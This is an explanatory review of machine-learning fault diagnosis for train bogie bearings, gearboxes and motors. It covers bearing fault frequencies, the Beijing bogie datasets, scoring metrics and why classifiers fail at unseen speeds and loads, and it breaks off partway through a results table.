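# Machine-learning fault diagnosis on trains when operating conditions change or are unknown

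## Fault diagnosis on trains and what an operating condition is

Fault diagnosis on trains means deciding, from measurements of a running train, whether one of its parts has a defect and what kind. Railways have long relied on inspections at fixed intervals and on the judgement of experienced staff. Researchers now also train machine-learning classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to sort a new recording into a category such as "healthy" or "cracked gear tooth". *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (Bouketta, Niar and Ouarnoughi, 2026) reviews 68 studies that apply deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) to faults in trains, tracks and their surroundings.

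Faults on trains are hard to diagnose because a train's signals constantly change for harmless reasons. Vibration, current and temperature readings vary as the train speeds up, brakes, runs through curves, and picks up or drops off passengers. A classifier trained on damaged bearings at one speed may miss the same damage at another speed, or raise an alarm over a healthy part.

### The bogie and its faults

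A rail vehicle rests on bogies, the wheeled frames under each end of the car. A bogie usually holds two wheelsets, each an axle with a wheel fixed at either end. The bogie carries the car, guides it along the track and softens shocks from the rails. On a powered bogie, a traction motor turns the small gear of a gearbox, which drives a large gear that turns the axle at a lower speed. Each end of the axle runs in a bearing inside a housing called the axle box, and the weight of the car passes through these bearings to the wheels.

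Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Fault Diagnosis of Mechanical Bearings Based on Transfer Learning*, call bearings the main source of equipment failures in the transmission of high-speed trains. A bearing has an inner ring that turns with the shaft, an outer ring that stays still in the housing, balls or rollers between the rings, and a cage that keeps the rollers apart. Overheating, poor lubrication and corrosion damage the surfaces. Each time a roller passes over a damaged spot, it makes a small knock, and the knocks repeat for as long as the shaft turns. The damage can cause delays and, at worst, derailment.

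For the other parts, most of the causes and effects of failure below come from *Multilevel fault diagnostics for railway applications using limited historical data* (Aimiyekagbon, Löwen and colleagues, 2025), which analyses the failure modes of the MONOCAB, an experimental German monorail vehicle. According to the paper, the wheelsets of conventional trains fail in similar ways.

| Part | What goes wrong | Usual causes | Effect | Sensors |
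|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traction motor | Short circuit, broken rotor bar, bowed rotor, bearing damage | Failed insulation, fatigue, overload | Power loss, overheating | Current sensors on the motor cable, accelerometers |
| Gearbox | Worn, chipped, cracked or missing tooth, bearing damage | Fatigue, overload, poor lubrication | Power loss, noise, extra load on the other teeth | Accelerometers near the input and output shafts, microphones |
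| Axle-box bearing | Damage to a ring, roller or cage, overheating | Poor lubrication, contamination, overload | Noise, vibration, a blocked axle | Accelerometers and temperature sensors |
| Wheel | Flat spots, cracks | Emergency braking and slipping (flats), fatigue and overload (cracks) | Noise and a rough ride, derailment after a crack | Accelerometers, cameras |

Most fault diagnosis on trains relies on accelerometers, which measure vibration. Aimiyekagbon and colleagues advise placing each one close to the part it monitors, because neighbouring parts can mask a fault's vibration or weaken it before it reaches the sensor. Even then, vibrations from different parts mix. Rico, Raghavan and Jayavelu (2025), in *Compound Fault Diagnosis for Train Transmission Systems Using Deep Learning*, found that their classifier did worse on gearbox faults, and attributed this to the gearbox's direct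 connection with the motor and both axle boxes. Electrical faults can be easier to detect in the current than in vibration. On a subway-bogie test rig, a short circuit in the motor added peaks to the current signal near 3, 6 and 9 kHz, whereas a healthy motor had its main high-frequency peaks near 8, 16 and 24 kHz.

### From sensor to fault class

The study by Rico and colleagues covers every step from sensor to diagnosis. Their data come from the same test rig, which belongs to Beijing Jiaotong University (BJTU). Its sensors deliver 21 channels at 64,000 readings per second (64 kHz). A channel is the stream of numbers from one sensor in one direction, and a recording is the set of streams stored from one run.

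Rico and colleagues cut each recording into one-second slices, called windows, which each hold 64,000 numbers per channel and serve as one input to the classifier. For each part, they keep the channels that have a direct mechanical connection to it, since vibration at the left axle box may be irrelevant to a fault in the motor. A Fourier transform turns each window into a spectrum, a list of 32,000 values that give the strength of the signal at each frequency. They rescale the spectra according to the motor's speed and feed them to a small neural network, which labels each input "normal" or "anomaly" for one particular fault. Seventeen such networks, one per fault, cover the motor, the gearbox and the two axle boxes.

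The length of the window affects whether a sample captures a defect. *Pseudo-fault data enhanced relation network for fault detection and localization* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rig but cuts its signals into samples of 2,048 readings, or 32 milliseconds. At the rig's lowest motor speed, 20 turns per second, the motor completes about two thirds of a turn in that time. The axle completes only about a tenth of a turn, because the gears between them have 16 and 107 teeth. A one-second window covers about three axle turns at that speed, so a defect that knocks once per axle turn appears in every one-second window but in only some of the 32-millisecond ones.

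A window is a table of numbers with T time steps and C channels, and the classifier is a function f: ℝ^(T×C) → {1, …, M} that assigns the window to one of M classes. *P2IFormer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the diagnosis of axle-box bearings this way. Under this definition, f returns one of the M classes for any input, including a window with a type of fault or a speed that never occurred in training.

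Engineers divide fault diagnosis into three tasks. Detection is determining whether a fault exists, isolation is determining which fault it is, and identification, in the strict sense, is determining how large it is. Detection may be enough to send a train to the depot, but the depot needs isolation to know which part to take out. Isolation is also harder than detection. Aimiyekagbon and colleagues trained a classifier on 51 BJTU recordings and tested it on 102 others. Its F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed faults and false alarms) was 0.79 when it had to name the exact fault and 0.97 when it only had to name the right component. Most of its errors therefore confused faults within the same component, such as two gearbox faults.

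### Operating conditions and their labels

An operating condition is the speed, load and surroundings under which a machine runs while someone measures it. A metro train passes through many operating conditions between two stations. The motor pulls hard as the train leaves the platform, runs lightly at line speed and then brakes. Curves press the wheels sideways against the rail and load the bearings along the axle. The axle boxes carry tonnes more at rush hour than on the last train of the night. Track quality and weather are also part of the operating condition. What counts as normal depends on the operating condition. Bouketta and colleagues give the example of hot brakes, which are expected on a long descent but are a warning sign on level track.

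A condition label records the operating condition under which a measurement was taken, for instance "motor at 40 Hz, no lateral load". On a test rig, the label is known because the experimenter set the speed. A vibration logger bolted to a bogie can't provide this label if it has no link to the train's control system. *Rethinking the Role of Operating Conditions for Learning-based Multi-condition Fault Diagnosis* (2025) treats missing labels as the usual situation outside the laboratory. Its experiments use a gearbox dataset that includes speed and load, but the classifier receives only the vibration data.

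An unseen condition is one from which the classifier had no training data. If an operator collects all its training recordings on night test runs, with empty cars, on straight track, at 40 km/h, then a rush-hour run on a curved line at 70 km/h is unseen, even if the bearings have the same faults as in the training set.

Distribution shift is a difference between the statistics of the training data and those of the data the classifier later receives. Changes in load and speed alter the amplitude of a running-gear signal and move its energy to other frequencies, according to *Intelligent Fault Diagnosis System for Running Gear of High-Speed Trains* (2025). An unseen operating condition is a common cause of distribution shift, but a replacement sensor, a different bearing of the same model or a reprofiled wheel can also shift the data while speed and load stay the same.

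### Scoring a classifier

Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 axle-box bearings, of which 10 have a fault.

| | Classifier answers "faulty" | Classifier answers "healthy" |
|---|---|---|
| **Bearing is faulty** (10) | 7 | 3 |
| **Bearing is healthy** (990) | 30 | 960 |

A table of this kind is a confusion matrix. Four scores follow from it.

- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: (7 + 960) / 1,000 = 96.7%.
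- Recall is the share of true cases of a class that the classifier finds. For the faulty class it is 7 / 10 = 70%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy cases that the classifier reports as faulty: 30 / 990, or about 3%.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls of all classes. The recall of the healthy class is 960 / 990 = 97%, so the balanced accuracy is 83.5%.

Replacing the classifier with a rule that always answers "healthy" raises accuracy to 99%, although the rule never finds a fault. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. Bouketta and colleagues say that fault rates in railway operation are typically below 1%. Accuracy is most misleading when faults are this rare, yet it was the most common score in their survey, reported by 42 of the 68 studies.

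The Beijing data have the same problem. The final test set of Rico and colleagues has 252 samples, and each of their 17 networks has to identify the samples that contain one particular fault. For a damaged outer ring in the gearbox bearing, that is 6 of the 252. Averaged over the 17 faults, a rule that always answered "normal" would be right about 90% of the time. The networks reached 93.9%. The description of this figure as a binary accuracy suggests that it is an average over the 17 networks. If so, they beat the rule by about four points. The networks may still be useful, but accuracy is a poor measure of their usefulness.

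The two kinds of error also differ greatly in cost. Bouketta and colleagues estimate that a missed brake fault can lead to an incident costing €100,000 or more, while a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary inspection costing a few hundred euros. At €100,000 per missed fault and €300 per false alarm, the classifier in the table costs €309 per bearing checked and the always-healthy rule costs €1,000. These figures overstate the damage, since not every missed fault ends in an incident and the next check may catch it. But even with a considerably lower cost per missed fault, the classifier would still cost less than the always-healthy rule, although the rule is more accurate. Only 2 of the 68 studies weighted errors by cost.

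A single false alarm does little harm, but a fleet produces many of them. An eight-car train with two bogies per car has 64 axle-box bearings. If each bearing is checked once a day with a false-alarm rate of 3%, the depot would receive about two false alarms per train a day. Staff who keep finding healthy bearings will probably stop responding to alarms quickly.

### The Beijing subway bogie datasets

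Most public bearing data come from general laboratory machines. *An In-Depth Tutorial on BJTU-RAO Bogie Datasets for Fault Diagnosis* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first public fault datasets for train transmissions, which were also used in an international data challenge in 2024. The datasets cover one healthy state and 50 faulty ones, each under nine operating conditions, for a total of 459 combinations.

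They come from a laboratory rig at half the scale of a real subway bogie. An AC motor drives a gearbox with helical gears, the gearbox drives an axle with an axle box at each end, and electro-hydraulic equipment applies the load. Three-axis accelerometers are mounted at six places: both ends of the motor, the input and output sides of the gearbox, and the two axle boxes. They provide 18 of the 21 channels, and the other three are the motor's phase currents.

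The nine operating conditions combine three motor speeds (20, 40 and 60 Hz, or turns per second) with three lateral loads (−10, 0 and +10 kN). The lateral load represents the sideways force in a curve, and its sign presumably represents the direction of the curve.

| Lateral load | 20 Hz | 40 Hz | 60 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 kN | Condition 1 | Condition 4 | Condition 7 |
| +10 kN | Condition 2 | Condition 5 | Condition 8 |
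| −10 kN | Condition 3 | Condition 6 | Condition 9 |

This grid is useful for experiments because a researcher can withhold a speed or a load from training and then test the model on it. But it is much simpler than a day in service, because each recording has one constant speed and one constant load. No recording includes a train accelerating away from a platform, and the grid does not vary passenger weight or weather. *Intelligent Fault Diagnosis System for Running Gear of High-Speed Trains* uses test data for the Chinese CR400BF high-speed train that span nearly a hundred combinations of speed, static load and excitation.

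Duan and colleagues list 16 single faults among the Beijing states: four in the motor, eight in the gearbox and four in the left axle box. Other states combine faults, such as a short circuit in the motor with a missing gear tooth. Their list includes no wheel faults.

The experimenters made all of these faults on purpose. Railways have few recordings of natural faults because trains run healthy for long periods and, as Duan and colleagues remark, nobody can accept running a transmission with a known fault just to record it. The manufacturer may keep whatever data do exist. Aimiyekagbon and colleagues point out that recordings from newly instrumented trains may contain only healthy running and may never reach the operator. Bouketta and colleagues identified 32 datasets on railway faults of all kinds, of which fewer than a third are fully public.

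Researchers also use artificial damage in work on real vehicles. *Airborne Sound Analysis for the Detection of Bearing Faults in Railway Vehicles* (2023) describes an attempt to detect bearing faults by sound on actual trains, for which researchers damaged two motor bearings and one gearbox bearing to imitate different stages of pitting and fatigue. A naturally damaged part also shows other effects of use, such as old grease and wear elsewhere, which a deliberately damaged part may lack. Data from test rigs also differ from data recorded in service. Gao and colleagues describe test-bench data as low in noise and recorded under fixed loads, and they report that models trained on such data do worse when applied directly to trains in service.

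## How speed and load change the signal of a fault

A damaged bearing knocks at a rate that depends on its dimensions and the speed of its shaft, so the same damage gives a different signal when the train changes speed. Load mainly changes the strength of the knocks and barely affects their rate.

### How often a damaged bearing knocks

The rate at which a defect on a given bearing part produces impacts is its characteristic frequency. Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Guided Multi-View Transformer with Block Attention Residuals*, give the standard formulas for a bearing with a rotating inner ring:

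- Outer ring: f_o = (Z/2) · f_r · (1 − (d_b/D_p) · cos α)
- Inner ring: f_i = (Z/2) · f_r · (1 + (d_b/D_p) · cos α)
- Cage: f_c = (1/2) · f_r · (1 − (d_b/D_p) · cos α)
- Roller or ball: f_b = (D_p/(2·d_b)) · f_r · (1 − ((d_b/D_p) · cos α)²)

Here f_r is the shaft's rotation frequency in turns per second, Z is the number of rollers, and d_b is the diameter of one roller. The pitch diameter D_p is the diameter of the circle through the centres of the rollers. The contact angle α is the angle between the line of force through a roller and the plane perpendicular to the shaft.

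The formulas follow from rolling without sliding. The rollers travel round the shaft at the cage frequency f_c, which is a little under half the shaft's speed. In each turn of the cage, all Z rollers pass any spot on the outer ring, so f_o = Z · f_c. A spot on the inner ring moves with the shaft and overtakes the rollers, so f_i = Z · (f_r − f_c). The last formula gives the rate at which a roller spins about its own axis. A damaged spot on the roller can hit both rings during one spin, which is why *Method for Vibration Response Simulation and Sensor Placement Optimization* (2012) puts the knock rate of a damaged ball at twice its spin frequency.

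All four frequencies are proportional to the shaft's rotation frequency f_r, so dividing them by f_r cancels the speed. The result is a dimensionless number called the order, O = f / f_r. An order of 8 means eight events per shaft turn at any speed. For the axle-box bearing in the Beijing datasets, Liang and colleagues calculate orders of 8.071 for the outer ring, 10.929 for the inner ring, 0.425 for the cage and 3.164 for the spin of a roller. The first two add up to 19, the number of rollers, as the formulas require.

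The axle on the Beijing rig turns at 16/107 of the motor speed, which gives these rates in knocks or turns per second:

| | Motor at 20 Hz | Motor at 40 Hz | Motor at 60 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axle rotation | 2.99 | 5.98 | 8.97 |
| Outer-ring fault | 24.1 | 48.3 | 72.4 |
| Inner-ring fault | 32.7 | 65.4 | 98.1 |
| Cage rotation | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Roller spin | 9.5 | 18.9 | 28.4 |

An outer-ring fault at a motor speed of 60 Hz knocks 72.4 times per second. An inner-ring fault knocks at the same rate when the motor turns at about 44 Hz, because it produces 1.35 times as many knocks per revolution (10.929 / 8.071). A classifier trained on 60 Hz data to associate 72 knocks per second with a damaged outer ring would therefore name the wrong part at 44 Hz if it relied on the rate alone. It needs the shaft speed or some other clue to avoid the mistake.

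It also needs the speed of the correct shaft. The gearbox bearing on the same rig turns with the motor, not the axle. Its fault orders are 5.111 for the outer ring and 7.889 for the inner ring. At a motor speed of 20 Hz, an outer-ring fault there produces about 102 impacts per second, roughly four times as many as the same fault in the axle box.

Gear teeth similarly mesh at a frequency equal to the number of teeth times the rotation frequency. The 16-tooth gear on the Beijing rig therefore produces vibration at 320 Hz when the motor turns at 20 Hz and at 960 Hz when it turns at 60 Hz, with or without a fault. A missing tooth disturbs this vibration once per turn and adds sidebands, which are smaller peaks on either side of the meshing frequency. *Multi-mode Fault Diagnosis Datasets of Gearbox Under Variable Working Conditions* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports such a fault on a shaft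 that turned 14.84 times per second. The meshing peak was at 540.63 Hz and the sidebands were at 525.78 and 555.47 Hz, one rotation frequency away on each side.

The bearing formulas are not exact because rollers slip a little. Their contact angles vary, so some would run ahead of the others if the cage did not hold them together. According to *Semi-Automated Bearing Diagnostics*, a text from the test-rig maker SpectraQuest, this slip shifts the average knock rate away from the calculated one and makes the knocks slightly irregular. In *Multi-Event Dynamics Modeling and Bidirectional Radial Response Analysis of Localized Groove Defects*, Chai, Liu and Yang (2026) measured vibration on a ball bearing at 1,800 turns per minute and found that the intervals between knocks were 0.9% to 3.1% longer than calculated. The gap was largest for the narrowest groove, so part of it probably comes from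 the difficulty of timing weak knocks. Even 3% is small next to the 35% that separates the inner ring from the outer ring.

### Fixed resonances and growing vibration

Each knock is very short and sets the bearing and its housing ringing at their natural frequencies. These depend on the mass and stiffness of the parts and hardly at all on the speed, just as a bell struck twice as often still rings at the same pitch. In the signal of a bearing fault, the resonance frequencies therefore stay nearly fixed, while the rate at which the ringing restarts changes with speed.

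The ringing dominates what an accelerometer records. According to the SpectraQuest text, a plain spectrum of the raw signal contains almost nothing at the low multiples of the characteristic frequency. Engineers therefore keep only a band around a resonance, trace the envelope (the outline of the signal as the ringing swells and fades) and compute its spectrum, where the knock rate appears as a peak. To find the band, Liang and colleagues divide the 2 to 20 kHz range into 12 parts and, for each window, choose the part with the highest kurtosis, a measure of how spiky a signal is.

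Currents can also change in strength while their frequencies stay fixed. On the Beijing rig, Aimiyekagbon and colleagues found that the high-frequency peaks in the healthy motor's current stayed at the same frequencies at all three motor speeds but grew as the motor turned faster. These peaks are electrical and unrelated to the ringing of the housing, but a classifier that uses the current must likewise handle their change in strength.

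Vibration also tends to grow with speed, because the parts hit each other harder. Chai and colleagues simulated speeds from 300 to 3,000 revolutions per minute and found that the peak at the outer-ring frequency generally rose with speed, most steeply at the high end.

On a train, vibration doesn't grow smoothly with speed. Guan, Deng and Wang (2023), in *Dynamic response of axle box bearing for high-speed train*, modelled a vehicle whose wheels had worn into a slight polygon, with 20 shallow waves around the rim. The waves strike the rail at 288 Hz when the train runs at 150 km/h and at 576.5 Hz at 300 km/h. The higher frequency almost equals the wheelset's natural frequency of 577 Hz, so the wheelset resonates at 300 km/h. Modelling the wheelset as flexible rather than rigid raised the variation in the axle box's vertical acceleration about ninefold. A smaller peak appeared at 150 km/h,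 where the strike frequency is near another natural frequency, 274 Hz.

These results are simulated, but a field test on the line between Wuhan and Guangzhou supports the model at 300 km/h. The measured acceleration had a root mean square (RMS, a measure of average strength) of 24.3 g, against 22.9 g in the simulation, and the polygon's impacts appeared near 575 Hz in both. The test train's bearings were healthy, so strong vibration at the axle box can come from a particular combination of speed and wheel wear without bearing damage.

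Stronger vibration can also make a fault harder to recognise. Liang and colleagues examined windows from a bearing with a damaged outer ring, recorded on a second rig at 1,800 turns per minute without load. In the windows that their classifier got right, the power around the outer-ring order was typically 5.3 decibels above the background, or more than three times as high. In the windows it got wrong, the margin was only 0.5 decibels, although the typical RMS was six times higher.

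### What load does

A heavier load presses the rollers harder against the rings, which makes the knock from a defect stronger. In their simulation at a constant speed, Chai and colleagues raised the radial load, the force at right angles to the shaft, from 300 to 3,000 newtons. The peak at the outer-ring frequency grew steadily but stayed near 108 Hz. Widening the defect from 0.5 to 5 millimetres also made the peak about three times as high without changing its frequency. A classifier that relies on peak height can therefore confuse a small defect under a heavy load with a larger one under a light load. The simulation is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size, because Chai and colleagues did not calibrate its amplitudes against measurements.

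In an axle box, the weight of the car pushes the housing down onto the bearing, so the rollers at the top, in what engineers call the loaded zone, carry most of it. A defect in the outer ring stays in one place relative to this zone, so its knocks all have about the same strength. A defect in the inner ring passes through the zone once per axle turn, so its knocks get stronger and weaker at the rotation frequency, as Brüel & Kjær, a maker of vibration instruments, explains in an application note. This variation can help distinguish an inner-ring fault from an outer-ring fault with the same knock rate.

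The position of the defect also affects the signal. When Chai and colleagues moved the groove from the centre of the loaded zone to a point 90 degrees away, the vibration weakened in both directions they tracked, but faster in the direction of the load. Beyond about 40 degrees, the vibration was stronger at right angles to the load than along it. A single-axis sensor could therefore record a weaker signal merely because the damage was elsewhere on the ring.

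Test rigs are often designed to avoid this complication. In *Reconfigurable ADAMS Modeling of Localized Bearing Defects* (2026), the experimenters placed the defect at the bottom of the outer ring because the load on their rig passed through that point. This setup produces a clear signal but gives little information about damage outside the loaded zone.

Axle-box bearings on high-speed trains usually have two rows of tapered rollers, and Guan and colleagues point out that a larger sideways force along the axle directly increases the radial force on such rollers as well. On the Beijing rig the sideways load, when applied, is as large as the constant vertical load of 10 kN, so the simulated track curves are severe relative to the weight on the bearing.

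Speed usually changes the signal more than load does. *Rethinking the Role of Operating Conditions for Learning-based Multi-condition Fault Diagnosis* maps windows of raw gearbox vibration in two dimensions, with similar windows close together. Windows recorded at 1,500 and 2,000 revolutions per minute formed separate groups, whereas windows recorded at torques of 15 and 20 newton-metres mixed. However, this difference in load is much smaller than the changes a train goes through in service.

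Some bearing defects don't cause knocking at any speed. In *The Effect of Defect Size and Location in Roller Bearing Fault Detection*, Wen, Almutairi and colleagues (2025) tested roller and inner-ring defects that never made the metal surfaces collide, and the characteristic frequencies did not appear at any shaft speed they tried. Knocks appeared only after they extended an inner-ring defect across the full 20-millimetre width of the ring, so that the rollers dropped into it. The formulas give the rate at which a defect would knock if it did, so a signal without that rate doesn't prove that the bearing is healthy.

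### Changing speed and the length of the window

A spectrum is computed as if each frequency stayed constant throughout the window. If the shaft speeds up during the window, the knock rate rises with it and its peak smears over a range of frequencies. *Scaling-basis chirplet extracting transform and its application in bearing fault diagnosis* (2025) gives an example of a bearing with a damaged inner ring, where the shaft went from 14.1 to 23.5 turns per second and then back to 18.0. Neither the fault frequency nor the rotation frequency could be identified in the plain spectrum. Sampling the signal at equal steps of shaft angle, known as order tracking, removes the smear, but *Improved Order Tracking in Vibration Data Utilizing Variable Frequency Drive Signature* (2025) stresses that this method needs a speed signal synchronised with the vibration.

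A short window limits the smear because the speed has less time to change. If a metro train with wheels 0.84 metres across and axle-box bearings of the Beijing geometry accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, its outer-ring rate rises by about 3 Hz every second. A one-second window can separate frequencies 1 Hz apart, so the peak spreads over three steps of the spectrum and its tenth multiple over thirty. In a window of an eighth of a second, the rate rises by only 0.4 Hz, which doesn't show because that window can only separate frequencies 8 Hz apart.

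But a window of T seconds cannot separate frequencies closer than about 1/T, and a short one may contain very few knocks. Liang and colleagues use windows of 8,192 readings, or 0.128 seconds at 64 kHz. At the lowest motor speed, the axle completes only 0.38 of a turn in that time. The table compares this window with the two described earlier from the same rig.

| Window | Axle turns, motor at 20 Hz | Axle turns, motor at 60 Hz | Outer-ring knocks, 20 Hz | Outer-ring knocks, 60 Hz | Smallest separable gap |
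|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ms (Duan and colleagues) | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 31 Hz |
| 128 ms (Liang and colleagues) | 0.38 | 1.15 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 7.8 Hz |
| 1 s (Rico and colleagues) | 2.99 | 8.97 | 24 | 72 | 1 Hz |

With the 128-millisecond window, the same outer-ring fault gives about three knocks at the lowest speed and nine at the highest. At the lowest speed, an inner-ring defect may stay outside the loaded zone for the whole window and produce little signal. Speed changes can also make different faults hard to tell apart in the spectrum. An outer-ring fault at a motor speed of 60 Hz has a knock rate of 72.4 Hz, and an inner-ring fault at 40 Hz has a rate of 65.4 Hz. The window is too short to resolve this 7 Hz difference.

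Converting the spectrum to orders doesn't recover the lost detail. At the lowest speed, the smallest separable gap of 7.8 Hz corresponds to 2.6 orders, and the fault frequencies of the outer and inner rings are only 2.9 orders apart. Liang and colleagues interpolate the order spectrum onto 768 points between 0 and 16, a spacing of 0.02 orders, but this only adds points between the same few measured values.

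The number of shaft turns in a window of readings depends on the sampling rate and the shaft speed. In *Parametric Generalized Adaptive Moment Features (PG-AMF) for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2026), 8,192 readings cover 12 shaft turns, because the sensor records at 20,480 Hz and the shaft turns 30 times per second. In *HUST bearing* (2023), a laboratory dataset, 2,048 readings cover about one turn. The same window lengths would cover far fewer turns in axle-box data, because axles turn slowly.

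Researchers also choose short windows because they yield more training examples. *Real-Time Vibration-Based Bearing Fault Diagnosis Under Time-Varying Speed Conditions* (2023) measured how fast the motor's speed could change and then chose windows of 0.1 seconds, which gave 21,000 examples. But in *Simultaneous Energy Harvesting and Bearing Fault Detection using Piezoelectric Cantilevers* (2025), cutting the window from 0.3 to 0.1 seconds lowered the classification accuracy of every device tested.

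### Influences that are neither speed nor load

The track shakes the axle box directly because there is no suspension between the wheelset and the axle box. *Quantitative Detection of Vertical Track Irregularities under Non-Stationary Conditions* (2024) uses axle-box vibration to measure the track. In the model of Guan and colleagues, uneven track acts mainly below 100 Hz. All the knock rates in the table for the Beijing axle box are also in that range, so rough track can hide them in a plain spectrum. The ringing is in the kilohertz range, so filtering for it should remove most of the track's contribution. Impacts at rail joints and switches are harder to filter out because they can excite the same resonances as a bearing defect.

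Wheel wear has the best-documented effect. Guan and colleagues varied the height of the polygon's waves from 0.01 to 0.05 millimetres and found that the axle box vibrated more as the height increased, at every speed. The wheels they measured had waves averaging 0.03 millimetres. Maintenance changes the signal again. The high-speed train studied in *EMD-Based Methodology for the Identification of a High-Speed Train* (2018) has its wheels worked on three or four times a year. Reprofiling cuts a wheel back to a round shape, which also makes it smaller. A wheel that has lost 5% of its diameter turns about 5% faster at the same train speed, so knock rates calculated from the train's speed and the original diameter are about 5% too low, a larger error than slip would cause.

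Temperature affects the signal through the lubricant. A film of grease or oil cushions the impacts, and its thickness and damping vary with temperature, speed and load. Chai and colleagues' simulation has no such film, so they expect it to exaggerate the sharpness of the impacts, but they do not estimate by how much. Chen and colleagues kept their laboratory within a range of 2 °C to reduce measurement errors, so their data do not show how the signal differs between cold and hot weather. Weather has a more direct effect on classifiers that use bearing temperature as an input. *A Time-Delay Low-Rank Reconstruction and Attention-BP-LSTM Framework for Axle-Box Bearing Temperature Prediction* (2026) lists the surroundings, the train's speed and the type and severity of the fault among the factors that affect bearing temperature.

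A sensor's mounting determines which resonances reach it and how strongly. Liang and colleagues searched for resonances between 2 and 20 kHz on the Beijing rig but between 15 and 25 kHz on their own rig, and they warn that a different sensor position may require a new search range. *A Physics-Guided Dual-Sensor Framework for Bearing Fault Diagnosis in PMDC Motor Drives* (2026) reports a test on a small motor with a gearbox that moved one accelerometer and kept the bearing, torque and processing the same. The test included only one recording per bearing state and position, too few to separate the effect of position from ordinary variation between runs.

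## Why classifiers fail in unseen conditions, and by how much

Training reduces a classifier's average error over its training windows, so nothing corrects the mistakes it would make in an operating condition that contributes no windows. *Multi-Condition Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of about 200 studies, warns that a change of condition can make a diagnostic model fail completely. Results in published tests range from no loss of accuracy to accuracy lower than always answering "healthy" would give.

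### Error in each condition

Let X be a window, Y its true class and C the operating condition in which the sensor recorded it. The error of a classifier f in condition c is

R_c(f) = P(f(X) ≠ Y | C = c),

the probability that f names the wrong class for a window from that condition. The overall error is the average of these values,

R(f) = Σ_c π_c · R_c(f),

where π_c is the share of windows that come from condition c.

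Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of windows in eight conditions and on 60% in the ninth. If each condition supplies an equal share of the windows, the average error is 7.6%. A reader who sees only the corresponding accuracy of 92.4% cannot tell that the classifier is useless in the ninth condition. If trains spend 40% of their running time in that condition, the error in service is 24.6%, although the error within each condition, R_c, is unchanged.

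Training minimises an estimate of the same sum, weighted by each condition's share of the training data. An unseen condition has a share of zero, so its error does not affect the sum, however large it is.

### New inputs and changed meanings

The statistics of windows and classes in a condition are a product of two terms:

P(x, y | c) = P(x | c) · P(y | x, c).

P(x | c) is how often each input x occurs in operating condition c, and P(y | x, c) is how likely each class y is given that input and condition. Statisticians call a change in P(x | c) alone covariate shift, and a change in P(y | x, c) concept shift.

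Suppose a classifier diagnoses the axle-box bearing on the Beijing rig from the knock rate alone and is trained at motor speeds of 20 and 40 Hz. At these speeds, an outer-ring fault produces 24.1 and 48.3 knocks per second, and an inner-ring fault produces 32.7 and 65.4. At 60 Hz, the rates are 72.4 for an outer-ring fault and 98.1 for an inner-ring fault. If the classifier gives each rate the class of the nearest training example, it would label both as inner-ring faults, because 65.4 is the nearest example each time. It would therefore identify every inner-ring fault at 60 Hz but no outer-ring fault. Adding a few 60 Hz recordings to the training data would fix this.

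At a shaft speed of 44 Hz, an inner-ring fault knocks as often as an outer-ring fault does at 60 Hz, so the same knock rate indicates a different fault at each speed. A classifier that uses only the knock rate can't be right at both speeds, however much data it is trained on. If the two cases are equally common, it gets at least half of them wrong. Adding the shaft speed as an input removes the ambiguity.

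A raw window contains more than the knock rate. On the same rig, the gear teeth mesh at 960 Hz when the motor turns at 60 Hz and at 704 Hz when it turns at 44 Hz, so a network that reads the whole waveform could in principle work out the speed. A classifier that receives only a few summary values per window loses such clues.

### A vibration threshold at a new speed

RMS, a common measure of vibration strength, depends heavily on speed. Suppose that a healthy bearing's RMS grows with the square of the speed and that a fault doubles the RMS at any given speed. The following values are invented and noise-free.

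| | 600 rpm | 800 rpm | 1,000 rpm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy bearing | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Faulty bearing | 0.72 | 1.28 | 2.00 |

A classifier trained at 600 and 800 rpm goes wrong at 1,000 rpm as follows:

1. In the training data, healthy values reach at most 0.64 and faulty values start at 0.72. A threshold of 0.68 separates them without error.
2. At 1,000 rpm, a healthy bearing has an RMS of 1.00. This is above 0.68, so the classifier calls it faulty.
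3. A faulty bearing has an RMS of 2.00 and also triggers the alarm. The classifier finds every fault, and its false-alarm rate is 100%.

Rescaling the values with the mean and spread of the training data doesn't help, because it moves the threshold and the new values together, so every classification stays the same.

The error reverses if 600 rpm is the speed missing from training. Training at 800 and 1,000 rpm puts the threshold at about 1.14, so the classifier labels the faulty bearing at 600 rpm, whose value is 0.72, as healthy.

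The results can be even worse when the missing speed lies between the training speeds. At 600 and 1,000 rpm, the training values in increasing order are healthy (0.36), faulty (0.72), healthy (1.00) and faulty (2.00). A decision tree, which splits the data by a series of thresholds, can fit all four with cuts at 0.54, 0.86 and 1.50. At 800 rpm, it then classifies the healthy bearing (0.64) as faulty and the faulty one (1.28) as healthy. Logistic regression, a linear model, can place only one threshold on a single input. Fitted to the same four values, it puts the threshold at about 0.95, which misclassifies two of them but classifies both bearings correctly at 800 rpm.

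### Holding out a speed: the JNU data

*Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (Leyva-Vazquez, Rumbaut Rangel and colleagues, 2026) reports leave-one-condition-out tests on two public laboratory datasets. The JNU data, from Jiangnan University in China, cover healthy bearings and bearings with a small artificial notch in the inner ring, the outer ring or a roller. Each state has one recording at each of three speeds (600, 800 and 1,000 rpm).

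The researchers cut the recordings into windows of 1,024 readings and computed 12 statistics for each window, including RMS, peak value and kurtosis. Seven of the 12 depend on the strength of the vibration. They trained three models on these statistics: a random forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, and logistic regression. An ensemble averaged the class probabilities of all three. In each test, they trained the models on data from two speeds and tested them on data from the third.

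| Speed held out | Ensemble accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Healthy recall | Random forest | XGBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 rpm | 24.66% | 37.01% | about 0 | 22.29% | 23.50% | 30.28% |
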